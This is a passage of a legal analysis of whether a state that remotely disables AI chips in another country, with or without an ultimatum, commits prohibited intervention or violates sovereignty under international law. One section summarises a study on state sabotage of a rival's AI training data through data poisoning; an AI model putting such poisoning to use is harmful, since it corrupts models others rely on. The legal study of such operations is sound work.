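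### The narrow view of coercion

Some lawyers draw a broader conclusion from this history, arguing that coercion covers only the acts that states have specifically agreed to call coercion, namely using or threatening force and supporting armed rebels. These acts include funding the contras but not cutting a sugar quota, which on this view fully explains the result in *Nicaragua*. They do not include disabling chips either, so A's ultimatum would not be intervention, though it may be hostile and may breach some other rule.

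Under the narrow view, governments can know in advance what the rule forbids, and judges cannot use a vague word to outlaw practices that many states defend. This view also protects sanctions, which governments often use because the alternatives are doing nothing or going to war.

Its main weakness is that the non-intervention rule would add hardly anything to the United Nations Charter's ban on force and threats of force, except a ban on giving rebels money or intelligence. Caroline Krass made a similar point in her 2023 speech as general counsel of the US Defense Department. She said that defining coercion as force alone was "unduly limited", since the rule makes sense only if it differs from the ban on force.

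The narrow view also fits poorly with how governments treat new technology. Governments that have published positions on cyber operations generally accept that some interference with elections is prohibited intervention, even though secretly changing a vote count involves no force and no rebels. A supporter of the narrow view can add election hacking to the list, but governments put it there by applying a general idea of coercion to new facts. B can ask them to apply the same idea to AI chips.

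### The argument from blackmail

If coercion covers more than force and support for rebels, some test has to distinguish it from hard bargaining. A will say that a state cannot coerce another by threatening to do something it has a right to do. A may lawfully stop selling chips to B and may lawfully ask B to repeal a tax, so it seems that A may also threaten to stop selling chips unless B repeals the tax.

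Two lawful acts can be unlawful when combined, as in blackmail. Suppose a man sees his neighbour illegally dumping waste. He may report her to the police, and he may ask her for money. But in many countries he commits a crime if he threatens to report her unless she pays. The threat lets him use her fear of prosecution for his own profit. By analogy, A could break the non-intervention rule by using a lawful power over exports to control B's tax policy.

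But trade negotiators do something similar every day. For example, one government might say it will keep its tariff on steel until another opens its car market. The first government is threatening to do something lawful to change a policy that the other is entitled to decide freely. If every such threat were intervention, states could hardly negotiate about trade.

Domestic courts avoid this result by asking whether the threat is an acceptable way to pursue the demand. German courts ask whether using the threat for that purpose is "reprehensible". In English law, a threat is blackmail only if the demand it supports is "unwarranted". A union leader may threaten a strike to win higher wages for members, but not to extract a private payment from the employer.

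The non-intervention rule has no comparable filter. It lets A press B to obey the law, but it does not separate fair from unfair pressure on matters B is free to decide. A court could develop a filter by asking whether the threat and the demand concern the same subject. It might accept a threat to stop chip sales unless B prevents chip smuggling, but reject a threat to stop them unless B repeals a tobacco law. But states have not agreed to that test, and they often trade concessions on unrelated subjects.

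*Nicaragua* also offers little support for the blackmail argument. Nicaragua's counsel made the related argument that individually lawful measures became unlawful when the United States combined them. That argument concerned the accumulation of measures, not the linking of a threat to a demand. But the judges knew that the United States wanted Nicaragua to change its policies, and they still did not treat the economic measures as intervention.

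Blackmail shows that threatening a lawful act can be wrongful, contrary to A's claim, but it does not establish that international law now forbids A to threaten an export ban. B's case is much stronger if disabling the chips would itself be unlawful.

### Refusing new chips and disabling installed ones

When A stops selling chips to B, as the United States has done to some countries through export controls, it withholds its own goods. B may have to abandon plans for new data centres, but its existing ones keep running, and it can look for another supplier while its chips last. When A disables chips already installed, it stops property on B's territory from working. B loses the use of something it has paid for, possibly within seconds.

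The embargo on Nicaragua was a refusal to trade. It stopped Americans from exporting tractors and spare parts, but any American tractors already in Nicaragua could run until they needed a part. The Court had no reason to consider whether the United States could lawfully disable them remotely, so A cannot treat the ruling on economic measures as a ruling on remote shutdown.

The law often distinguishes between declining to give something and taking it away, even when the result is the same. A bank may refuse a customer a loan, but it may not empty the customer's account merely because either would leave the customer short of money. A might point out that a long embargo would also eventually leave a country with no useful chips. That is true, but it may not justify disabling the chips the country already has.

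A might also argue that B's companies never fully owned what they bought, because they own the silicon but use the firmware under a licence that may let the maker change it. This argument could matter in a contract dispute between the maker and its customer, but it does not give A's government authority over machines in B. A right to update software also does not normally include a right to make the hardware useless.

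The distinction depends on what A does to the machines, not on how A's message reaches them. If the chip maker stops issuing updates, it withholds its own work, which is closer to a refusal to sell. If the maker sends an update containing an instruction to stop, it disables the chips, even though the instruction arrives through the ordinary maintenance channel. A lapsed licence is harder to classify because A sends nothing, yet a working machine in B stops.

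Renting chips abroad leaves B with weaker legal protection. If B's ministries run their models in a data centre in A, A can close their accounts without touching anything on B's territory. The disruption may be just as severe as if A had disabled chips in B's capital, but legally A has refused a service. A government worried about foreign pressure therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to keep its most important chips at home.

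Refusing to sell can also be unlawful when it breaks a promise about trade. World trade rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another, with exceptions that include one for security. The 1956 treaty similarly made the embargo on Nicaragua unlawful. B needs no such promise to complain about disabled chips if the shutdown violates its territorial sovereignty.

### Whether a remote shutdown violates sovereignty

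Territorial sovereignty is a state's right to exclusive authority over its territory. Another state can violate it without causing damage. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that unauthorised overflights by American aircraft infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty. A would also violate B's sovereignty if A's government secretly sent a technician into B to unplug a data centre. It is less clear whether A violates B's sovereignty by stopping the same machines with a signal sent from A's territory.

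Most governments that have addressed the question accept that a remote cyber operation can violate sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records unanimous agreement among its experts on this point. It accepts that an operation can violate sovereignty if it causes physical damage, or if the victim has to repair or replace hardware to get it working again. It sets no threshold for operations with milder effects because the experts could not agree on one.

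The method of shutdown could therefore matter. If A's signal permanently burns out a component in each chip, so that B has to replace it, B would have a strong claim even under a demanding threshold. If A instead applies a software lock that it can later remove, A will say that it has damaged nothing. B can reply that only A can remove the lock, and that until A does, the chips are as useless as broken ones. This reply is persuasive, but B could not be sure it would succeed, given the disagreement among the Tallinn experts.

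Some governments set a lower threshold for a breach of sovereignty. France has said that producing effects on its territory by digital means may be a breach. Costa Rica believes that even cyber espionage may be one in some circumstances. Spies usually try to leave the target system running, so a government that holds this view should find it easier to conclude that disabling a data centre is a breach.

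The United Kingdom disagrees with the majority. Its attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle behind specific rules, such as the bans on force and intervention, and that the government did not accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. Some American government lawyers had argued this earlier, but the United States has not officially adopted it. On the British view, a shutdown that was neither force nor prohibited intervention would not break international law merely because it affected machines in B.

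There is a serious argument for the British position. States enter each other's networks all the time, mostly to spy, and victims rarely say that every intrusion breaks the law. A rule of sovereignty without an agreed threshold might make much of this conduct unlawful, or governments might ignore the rule. But as of 2023, every other state that had formally taken a position on the issue treated sovereignty as a rule.

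The concern about routine espionage also has little to do with chip shutdown, which is meant to stop something from working. A court could hold that disabling a data centre violates sovereignty without deciding whether copying a file does. If the British view were accepted, the non-intervention rule would have to cover more, because it would be the main general protection against hostile cyber operations that fall short of force. The British government appears to recognise this. In 2022, its attorney general argued that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even if they did not force a state into a specific course of conduct.

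B's operators opened the maker's update channel for maintenance, and their consent does not extend to a foreign government's order to shut down the machines. This answers any argument by A that it did not break into anything because the channel was open.

### Threatening an unlawful act

The rights-violation view connects this dispute about sovereignty to coercion. It holds that a state coerces another if it threatens or commits any breach of international law against that state or its nationals to get what it demands. For example, China detained two Canadians to secure a Huawei executive's release. If the detentions were unlawful, then on this view China violated the two men's rights and also coerced Canada, because it used the detentions to press Canada's government.

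Under this view, ordinary sanctions are not intervention unless they break some other rule. Courts also don't have to decide whether a threat was fair or how much pressure was too much, because the test relies on obligations that states already have. Critics object that this adds little, since an act counts as intervention only if it is already unlawful.

The rights-violation view adds something important when a state has only made a threat. The Charter prohibits threats of force, but no comparable general rule appears to prohibit threats to violate sovereignty. If A threatened to disable B's chips but never did, B might therefore have no complaint about sovereignty. Under the rights-violation view, B could still complain of intervention as soon as it received the ultimatum.

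If disabling B's chips would violate B's sovereignty, then A in the Demand case is threatening an unlawful act to change B's choice of hardware supplier, which B may decide freely. Both elements of the *Nicaragua* test are then present, and B does not have to show that the shutdown would cause severe economic loss.

Costa Rica's position paper offers some support for this result, because it names ransomware attacks as a prominent example of conduct that breaches the non-intervention rule. In a typical attack, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment to unlock them. A's shutdown in the Demand case works the same way, except that A demands a change of policy instead of money. The comparison is imperfect, because the criminals usually break in while A uses access that the chip maker already has. Still, the paper shows a government applying the rule to locked computers without requiring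 that soldiers or rebels be involved.

Under the rights-violation view, A could avoid a finding of coercion by telling B to drop the rival supplier or receive no new chips. Refusing to sell would normally be lawful, unless A had a treaty obligation to sell, so B would have to rely on the severity of the loss. The distinction between refusing new chips and disabling old ones follows from a state's general freedom to choose its trading partners, which does not extend to disabling their equipment. It can still look arbitrary, since ten years without new chips might hurt B far more than a weekend without its old ones.

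The British position on sovereignty could also defeat B's argument. If a remote shutdown does not violate sovereignty, A has not threatened an unlawful act unless the shutdown would breach something else, such as a trade or investment treaty. B would again have to show severe harm or another reason the threat is coercive.

*Nicaragua* is also a problem for the rights-violation view. The American embargo breached the 1956 treaty, and the United States openly wanted Nicaragua to change its policies. On that view, the embargo looks very much like coercion, yet the Court held that the economic measures did not breach the non-intervention rule. The judges may never have considered the connection between the treaty breach and coercion. They dealt with intervention before the treaty, and Nicaragua had argued that the measures were coercive in combination, not that the embargo was coercive because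 it broke a treaty.

A narrower version of the rights-violation view would fit the judgment better. It would require a threat to break a rule that protects a state's authority over its own territory. American support for the contras would meet this requirement, as would a threat to disable chips inside B, if a remote shutdown can violate sovereignty. A threat to raise a tariff in breach of a trade agreement would not, because it is a threat to break a purely commercial promise, even if the tariff would cost B more than losing the chips.

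## Shutting down compute without making any demand

In the Denial case, State A disables the chips used for State B's national training programme and says nothing about it. B therefore has to argue that A coerced it by taking away its ability to carry out a decision that was B's to make.

Coercion without a demand is common in domestic law. A police officer who tows a car coerces the owner, even if the owner is asleep and never hears an order. The law is less settled on whether one state can coerce another in this way, and the governments that have tried to define coercion disagree about it.

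### Interventions that involve no demand

Lawyers already treat several acts, including support for rebels, as intervention even when the state responsible demands nothing. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids a state to finance or assist armed groups that aim to overthrow another government, whether or not the state wants something from that government. A state that secretly pays rebels helps them take part of a country out of its government's control, and it may prefer that the government never learns who paid them.

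Another example is premature recognition, in which a state recognises a breakaway region as an independent country before the region meets the legal conditions for statehood. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that lawyers generally agreed this was an act of intervention. The recognising state denies the parent state's authority over part of its territory without having to attach any condition.

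Governments cite election tampering more often than any other example of prohibited intervention. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects their statements. The United States calls manipulating another country's election results "a clear violation" of the rule, and Iran's armed forces list cyber manipulation of elections as an example of "gross intervention". Tampering with a vote count works best if the victim never finds out, since a government that knew about it could hold the election again. If coercion required a demand, or required the victim to know about it, the most successful tampering would fall outside the rule.

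These examples do not prove B's case on their own. Support for rebels contributes to violence, and recognition changes a region's legal standing without disabling anything. Someone who takes the narrow view of coercion can treat each as a separate prohibition that states happened to agree on. The Declaration's wording gives that view some support, because it covers coercing a state "in order to obtain" something in one sentence and rebels in the next. Election hacking is harder to treat this way because the Declaration does not mention it.

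*Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard English treatise, defines intervention in a way that could cover all these acts. The interference must be "forcible or dictatorial, or otherwise coercive", and must in effect deprive the target state "of control over the matter in question". The definition does not mention a demand, but it can be read in two ways. Loss of control may be what makes an act coercive, or it may be an extra condition for an act that is already coercive for some other reason. The second reading does not help B, and it has some support in the word "dictatorial", which suggests a state that gives orders. The British attorney general took the first reading when she adopted Oppenheim's wording in 2022.

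A could also rely on *Nicaragua*, where the Court condemned coercion "in regard to such choices, which must remain free ones". A might argue that B's choice is still free because B still wants its model and only lacks working chips. But the same argument would excuse a state that let people in another state vote as they liked and then changed the count.

A better objection is that almost any damage takes away control of something. A fault lasting one afternoon deprives B of all control over a single training run, but B keeps most of its control over AI policy as a whole even after losing its largest cluster. The result therefore depends on how the "matter in question" is described. The most sensible approach is to describe it as B's government did when it made the decision. If B's parliament voted to build a national model, the matter is whether B has that model, and A takes away control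 by making the project fail.

### How governments define coercion

The national statements that CCDCOE collects run up to 2024. Most concern cyber operations, but governments generally present them as applications of the ordinary rule against intervention.

| Government | What coercion means | An example it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Compelling an act or omission that a state "would not otherwise voluntarily pursue" | Any use of force |
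| Switzerland (2021) | Seeking to make a state act, or refrain from acting, in a way it otherwise would not | Possibly, paralysing a company vital to the economy |
| Norway (2021) | Compelling a course of action the state would not have chosen | Shutting down power or telecommunications to compel a course of action |
| Australia (2020) | Depriving a state of the ability to "control, decide upon or govern" inherently sovereign matters | Destabilising a financial system |
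| New Zealand (2020) | Intending to deprive a state of control over inherently sovereign functions | Deliberately causing significant loss of function in critical infrastructure |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Depriving a state of "freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely | Making hospital computer systems stop working |
| Canada (2022) | Causing effects that "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome" | Disabling an election commission days before a vote |

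The Dutch, Swiss and Norwegian governments describe a target state that changes its conduct. The other four governments also include, or focus on, a target state that loses control. If state A silently shut down state B's telephone network to weaken B, the shutdown would fit New Zealand's example of lost function in critical infrastructure but not Norway's, which requires A to be trying to compel B to do something.

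Governments that define coercion as compelling conduct do not always keep to that definition. Norway defines it that way but also says that altering another state's election results would breach the rule. Austria defines coercion as compelling a change in behaviour, but its example is a state that spreads false corruption stories about another government until that government resigns. Nothing in the example suggests that the state spreading the stories wanted any particular policy. Austria and Norway could answer that the victim was forced to accept a new government it did not choose. But if an unwanted outcome is enough, B can make the same argument about being unable to train a model it wanted.

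The Czech Republic defines coercion as an activity intended to deprive a state of its ability to control its affairs. It adds that a court must consider whether the activity caused the state to change its behaviour.

In its common position of January 2024, the African Union described coercion as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State", according to the text in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. The policy need not remove the target's freedom of choice completely or force it into a particular act. This definition requires less pressure than the Dutch one, and it carries weight because the Union has 55 member states. But it still concerns the target's will, and in the Denial scenario A does not try to change B's will. B would have to argue that preventing a state from doing what it has decided to do restrains its will. The Union called for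 further study of the definition.

The clearest support for B came in July 2025, when Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) that coercion may arise "even without an explicit demand, demonstrable motive, or intention to compel". The ministry wants the assessment to focus on practical effects and severity. Its examples are elections, public administration, essential services and internal security, so a training programme for a public health service is closer to them than one for a research model.

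New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade updated *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* in June 2025 but kept the 2020 wording on coercion. According to the ministry's announcement, *New Zealand's updated position statement* (2025), the changes mainly concerned collective countermeasures, due diligence and humanitarian law.

South Korea also published a position in 2025, but it gives B little help on coercion. Kim (2026), in *International Cyber Operations*, reports that the position forbids intervention through cyber operations, whether or not they reach the threshold of force, but mentions no definition of coercion. Shin (2025), in *National Position of the Republic of Korea*, writes that the government treats unauthorised access to its cyber infrastructure as a violation of sovereignty, but has not said whether such a violation is serious enough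 to justify countermeasures. B could cite South Korea on sovereignty if A's order to the chip maker counts as unauthorised access.

Neither definition has won general acceptance. Estonia, Italy and Romania also define coercion by a change in the target's conduct, so that approach is still common, but the statements with the most detail on disruption tend to include loss of control in the definition. Shin counted 33 national positions by July 2025, compared with 193 United Nations members, and points out that these positions show how a government reads the law but do not guarantee how it will act.

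### The Denial case under each definition

A would probably win under the Dutch definition, which requires that A compelled B to act or refrain from acting. B could argue that not training the model is an omission. But an omission normally involves a decision to hold back, and B's engineers were still trying to restart the run. The Dutch government also says that the goal of an intervention must be to change the target's behaviour, and A wanted the programme to fail whatever B did next.

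Under the British definition, B would probably win if the loss was serious enough. B was free to decide whether to have the programme, and A took away that choice. It would not matter that B's engineers spent the first week looking for a fault in the cooling system. The Canadian definition leads to the same result, since A has imposed an outcome. So does the Australian one, provided that a national AI programme counts as an inherently sovereign matter.

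The difference between the definitions leads to an odd result. Suppose A causes small, random faults in the chips every night for six months, hoping that B's ministers will decide the project is hopeless and cancel it. A still makes no demand, but it now aims to change B's behaviour, so its conduct fits the Dutch definition. A single shutdown that ended the project overnight would not fit, and it is hard to see why that should be the lawful act.

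The Dutch definition also gives A a reason to stay silent. If A warns B to stop training or lose the chips, it has made a demand and a threat, so B can immediately complain of coercion. B has no such complaint if A disables the chips without warning, even though most people would rather be warned.

A defender of the Dutch definition can fairly reply that a shutdown without a demand may still violate B's territorial sovereignty. This may explain some of the disagreement between governments. The Netherlands accepts that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, so it has less need for a broad idea of coercion than the United Kingdom does. Either government's pair of views gives B some protection. B should resist any attempt by A to combine the narrow Dutch view of coercion with the narrow British view of sovereignty, because the shutdown in the Denial case would then probably break neither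 rule.

B's engineers may also block A's shutdown signal before it does any harm, leaving B in control of its programme. A should still be responsible for the attempt, just as a foreign government is responsible for funding a coup that fails. The African Union says expressly that an unsuccessful attempt at intervention is unlawful. However, A would owe little reparation because B would have lost very little.

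### What A intended and why

If A shuts down compute without making a demand, its purpose is open to dispute because no ultimatum shows what it wants. Governments disagree about whether purpose matters. New Zealand calls coercive intention "a critical element of the rule". Germany says the acting state must intend to intervene, because the rule would otherwise be too broad. Costa Rica, by contrast, says it is enough for a state to intend coercion, use coercive methods or eventually cause coercive effects. Thailand does not require an intention to compel, but it does not say whether the acting state must at least mean to impair the function it damages.

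The effect that A intends is different from its motive. A might stop B's programme to protect its own companies from a competitor, or because it believes that the finished model would help terrorists make a pathogen. In both cases, A intends to stop the programme, and B loses the same thing. A's fear of terrorism is therefore no defence under New Zealand's definition. It could matter elsewhere, for example if A pleaded necessity, a narrow excuse for acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

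Under the Dutch definition, the same fear may help A. If A wants only to remove a danger, it may not care what B's policy is, as long as B cannot build the model. But if A hopes the loss will lead B to give up such projects, it does want to change B's behaviour. Courts would then have to separate two aims that officials often hold at once.

A may be targeting a company rather than B's government. Suppose a cloud company in B has resold chips to a buyer under sanctions, and A disables all 20,000 of the company's chips as punishment. B's national programme was running on 4,000 of them. If A did not know that, it did not intend to take anything from B's government, and the shutdown would probably not be intervention under a definition that requires intent. The resale is a pretext, however, if A chose the company because it hosted the programme.

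A may also have known that the programme would stop and gone ahead without caring whether it did. International law has not settled whether this counts as intention under the rule against intervention. English criminal courts allow a jury to find that a person intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain, even if he did not want it. The same approach would suit chip shutdowns, because a government that gives an order knowing it will end another country's national programme has decided to end that programme. New Zealand's position supports this approach, because it allows a court to infer intention from the effects of an operation in some circumstances.

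If intent were not required, B could prove its case much more easily, and A could not avoid responsibility by claiming that it was testing a security patch. But the rule would also cover accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines in many countries. If a government ordered an update for AI chips to close a real security hole, and the update failed in the same way, under this rule the government would have intervened in the affairs of dozens of states that it was trying to protect.

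Pollution raises the same difficulty. Smoke that drifts across a border may force the neighbouring government to spend money and close schools, but few people would call that coercion. Other rules, including sovereignty and the duty to prevent transboundary harm, can cover accidental damage. Governments regard intervention as a more serious wrong than a violation of sovereignty, which is a good reason to limit findings of intervention to states that meant to take control away from another state. B can accept this requirement of intent if courts will infer intent from evidence such as which chips stopped and when.

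### Sabotage of China's AI data

The closest published analysis of a silent attack on an AI programme concerns data rather than chips. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI. Their main example is data poisoning, in which an attacker secretly alters training data so that the model learns the wrong things. They stress that they are not recommending such an operation.

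Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, so the non-intervention rule is the main obstacle. Whether the poisoned data is public or private may help to decide whether the operation touches China's reserved domain, but it does little to show whether the operation is coercive. In their view, coercion depends on the intended outcome rather than on the corruption of the data. The operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or to "deprive it of some protected prerogative". They conclude that carefully designed operations could slow China's progress without breaking the rule, depending partly on where the data came from and how valuable it was to the development of AI.

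Two writers sympathetic to sabotage accept the idea that B needs, because the second half of their test is coercion by loss of control. In Denial, A intends the national programme to fail. If deciding to have such a programme is one of B's protected prerogatives, A has done what the two writers say may be coercive.

Their conclusion leaves A more room if A only slows B's programme. A state whose model arrives three months late still decides what to train and how to use it. A could cut the speed of the links between B's chips by a tenth and argue that it had hindered B without depriving it of anything. But Corn and Jensen consider sabotage as a way to decide a race for AI, and a delay too small to take control from China would probably also be too small to do that.

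They also say that carefully designed operations below the level of force would not "otherwise be barred by international law". Any government that treats sovereignty as a rule would find that hard to accept, since it could agree with everything Corn and Jensen say about coercion and still find the sabotage unlawful. Corn had argued in 2017, with Robert Taylor, that sovereignty is a principle and not a separate rule for cyber operations.

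### American chip export controls

If one state can coerce another by taking away its means to carry out a policy, the United States may already be coercing China. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, with the declared aim of holding back parts of China's technology. China is entitled to decide freely whether to develop its own chip production, and the restrictions have made that harder. Scholars who accept that depriving a state of control can be coercion have asked whether the restrictions deprive China of control over its chip production, but have left the question open.

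Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), by Shivam Kumar, describes the rules as they stood in June 2026. In January, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began reviewing applications case by case. Exporters must keep within volume caps linked to domestic sales, have independent laboratories test the chips, and check who their customers are. Chips made abroad also face a 25 per cent tariff before re-export to China. Days after the January change, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for two years.

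The January change loosened the controls, while the bill would tighten them for newer chips. The legal question is the same whichever chips are controlled, because the United States has withheld goods so that another country will lack a capability it is free to develop.

Governments regularly withhold goods to limit what other states can do. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports of nuclear technology. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that treaty did not require it to give up its programme. If withholding goods can be coercion because it deprives a state of control, the suppliers were arguably intervening in India's affairs until the group granted it an exemption in 2008. The same reasoning would apply to a country that refuses to sell jet engines to a rival's air force, or that sets tariffs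 to shrink another country's steel industry. States have never accepted a rule that broad, and in *Nicaragua* the Court said that a state may end trade relations unless it has promised to continue them.

A supporter of coercion by loss of control can avoid this result by asking what the target controlled in the first place. China's control over its own industry has never included a right to decide what American companies sell, so when they stop selling, China loses an opportunity that depended on someone else's consent. Sending a signal that disables chips already running in B is different from refusing to supply them, because A interferes with something B was operating for itself.

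The American Foreign Direct Product Rule does not fit this answer neatly. Under it, the United States claims the power to block the sale of a chip made in Taiwan with American design tools, even if no American company is directly involved in the sale. The United States is then stopping a willing foreign seller as well as withholding its own goods. But the seller's government may have the better complaint, because it loses some of its freedom to set its own export policy. Even Kumar, who thinks the American controls create an unfair hierarchy of states, relies on sovereign equality and the right to development, not on the non-intervention rule. He also accepts that states generally have a right to control exports from their territory.

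The same answer creates a problem for B if its chips need regular licences. A can say that B never fully controlled a machine that ran only with A's permission, so B lost nothing of its own when the permission ended. On that argument, the more control A builds into a chip before selling it, the weaker B's claim becomes. B's best reply is that the non-intervention rule protects its decision to run a training programme, and that B did control the programme, regardless of what it agreed about licences. If A withheld the licences to end the programme, it intended the same loss as a state that sends a stop signal. No court has had to choose between these arguments.

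### Cutting a submarine cable

Cutting a submarine cable is closer to a remote shutdown than an export ban is, because both the cut and the shutdown stop something that is already working. Submarine cables carry nearly all internet traffic between continents. A government that loses its connections may be unable to run its embassies' networks or settle payments abroad, even though nobody has asked it to change a policy. If loss of control can itself be coercion, a deliberate cut with these effects looks like a good example.

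The National University of Singapore's *The Silent Treatment*, a slide presentation on "coercion by cable cut", sets out both forms of coercion and then asks, "Who is being coerced?" The question is hard because a cable has at least two ends. In November 2024, two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day of each other, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Lithuania and Sweden. If a state had cut them on purpose, the target could have been any of those four countries, or none in particular. Intent is also hard to prove, because private companies own many cables and ships' anchors often break them by accident.

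Both problems are easier with chips. A licence issuer can pick out the chips in one country or even one building, and an attack that stops only B's national programme leaves little doubt about the target. The shutdown could still be an accident, but the issuer would have a record of the refused licence, whereas a dragged anchor leaves no such record.

The comparison is most useful for a government that keeps its computing abroad. Much of a submarine cable lies outside any state's territory, so a country cut off from the internet may have no complaint about its territorial sovereignty and have to rely on the law of the sea or the non-intervention rule. B would be in a similar position if its health ministry trained models in a data centre in State C and A disabled the chips there. Only C could complain that A had interfered with machines on its territory, even though B's programme is the one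 that failed. Under the British or Canadian definition, B could still claim that A had intervened in its affairs. Under the Dutch definition, B would probably have no claim against A for violating either its sovereignty or the non-intervention rule, unless A had been trying to change B's behaviour.

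## How severe the loss must be, and how dependence counts

If State A closes State B's accounts at a data centre in A, or stops selling chips to B, it may break no other rule that protects B. B then has no complaint under the narrow view of coercion or the rights-violation view, even if A is trying to make B change its tax law. Some international lawyers think B can still complain if the harm is grave enough. On this severity view, causing a serious loss can be coercive even if the act would otherwise be lawful.

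In coercion by demand, B's ministers compare what they would lose by obeying with what they would lose by refusing, and a lawful loss puts as much pressure on them as an unlawful one of the same size. When there is no demand, severity distinguishes an act that takes a decision out of B's control from one that only interferes with it. For example, altering the national vote count takes the election out of B's control, while hacking one voting machine only interferes with it.

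The severity view has to be consistent with *Nicaragua*, where the International Court of Justice did not treat the American aid cut, sugar quota cut and trade embargo as intervention. If the judges thought these measures were too mild, the threshold is high, but if they had some other reason, the judgment does not set a threshold.

### Germany's comparison

Germany took the position in a 2021 paper that a cyber operation may be a prohibited intervention if it is "comparable in scale and effect to coercion in non-cyber contexts". The Federal Foreign Office and the defence ministry prepared the paper, so it is good evidence of opinio juris. The scale and effect standard comes from the law on the use of force. As a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog points out, the International Court of Justice used it in *Nicaragua* to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident, and Germany applies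 it to intervention.

The comparison is somewhat circular, because coercion has no agreed meaning outside cyberspace either. Germany partly fills the gap by adding that, in coercion, the foreign state must significantly influence or thwart the target's internal processes, and the target's will must be "manifestly bent". Germany also warns against assuming coercion prematurely, and excludes sharp criticism and persistent requests.

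A shutdown that stops a national training programme clearly thwarts an internal process, but it may not bend B's will if A never told B what it wanted. However, Germany's own examples include disabling voting technology so that an election cannot take place, which also involves no demand. B could argue that if stopping an election is enough, stopping another major public decision can be enough too if the effects are similarly serious. Stopping most AI programmes would not have effects that serious.

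### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, contains the most detailed severity test that any group of governments has adopted. The EU created it after China put pressure on Lithuania in 2021. Under Article 2, a foreign country engages in economic coercion when it "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment to prevent or obtain a particular act by the EU or a member state, and so interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices".

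If B were a member state, most forms of chip shutdown could fit the definition. A "measure" includes an omission, so A could not escape by arguing that it had only failed to renew a licence. The preamble also covers harm to economic activity inside the EU that a foreign government causes through companies it directs there, such as a chip maker's local subsidiary. A silent shutdown fits less clearly. A did act to "prevent" something, but the definition seems to be written for cases where a government gives way under pressure, not cases where its machines have stopped.

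Five factors guide the decision:

- the measure's intensity, severity, frequency, duration, breadth and magnitude, and the pressure it creates
- whether the foreign country has a pattern of such interference
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty
- whether the country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter

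The preamble adds that the impact must be "sufficiently serious" or, in the case of a threat, that the threat must be credible. The instrument does not require a breach of trade law. According to a note by the French Sénat, this distinguishes it from the EU's other trade defences, which require proof that someone has broken World Trade Organization rules.

Whether a measure is serious enough depends on its aim as well as the economic loss it causes. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, a licensing delay may qualify as coercion when it is clearly linked to an attempt to force a policy change, even if its immediate commercial impact is limited. A moderate threat could therefore be coercive if the demand is that B hand over territory, but the threat would have to be much more severe if the demand is only that B adjust a technical standard.

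The first big test of this idea came in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with a 10 per cent tariff from 1 February, rising to 25 per cent in June, until the United States reached a deal to buy Greenland. The demand was extraordinary, although the tariffs were not by recent standards. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) said it was difficult to think of a clearer case of economic coercion in breach of international law.

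President Macron of France wanted the EU to use the instrument for the first time. Gijs and Griera (2026) reported in *EU Parliament to ask Commission to deploy trade bazooka* that Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, expected his colleagues to request an investigation. Trump then withdrew the threat. In *US Coercion and EU Responses*, the political scientist Joachim Schild argued that earlier American threats already fitted the definition.

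The instrument still appears to be unused. Zurstrassen and Schaupp wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* (November 2026) that the real question was whether member states could agree to deploy it. The Commission normally has four months to examine a case, and the Council of member governments then has eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. Further steps follow before any response, so a hospital system without its chips would face a long wait.

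The EU may soon have a faster tool, but it is meant for a different problem, mainly unfair competition, especially from China. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) says the Commission is expected to propose on 9 December an emergency brake that would let it restrict access to the EU market before finishing an investigation.

### What the regulation proves about custom

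B could use the regulation as evidence that international law prohibits severe economic pressure. In the preamble, the European Union states that the Friendly Relations Declaration's ban on coercive economic measures "reflects customary international law". It adds that such coercion is wrongful if it reaches a "qualitative or quantitative threshold" and the target had no duty to do what the coercing state wants. The legal claim is reasoned, and it comes from a region whose governments have generally opposed UN resolutions against economic coercion.

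An international organisation can contribute to custom, particularly where its members have given it exclusive power over a subject, as EU members have done for trade. But the Council can pass trade legislation by qualified majority, so the text does not prove what each of the 27 governments believes. The other 166 members of the United Nations took no part in adopting it, and they would have to accept the same rule, or at least not oppose it, before B could rely on that rule against a state outside Europe.

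The definition in Article 2 is also broader than the claim about customary law. The EU may break its own international obligations in response only "insofar as" the foreign measure is an internationally wrongful act, so it could find that A had committed economic coercion while accepting that A had broken no rule of international law. B should therefore quote the preamble, which describes when coercion is wrongful, rather than the definition.

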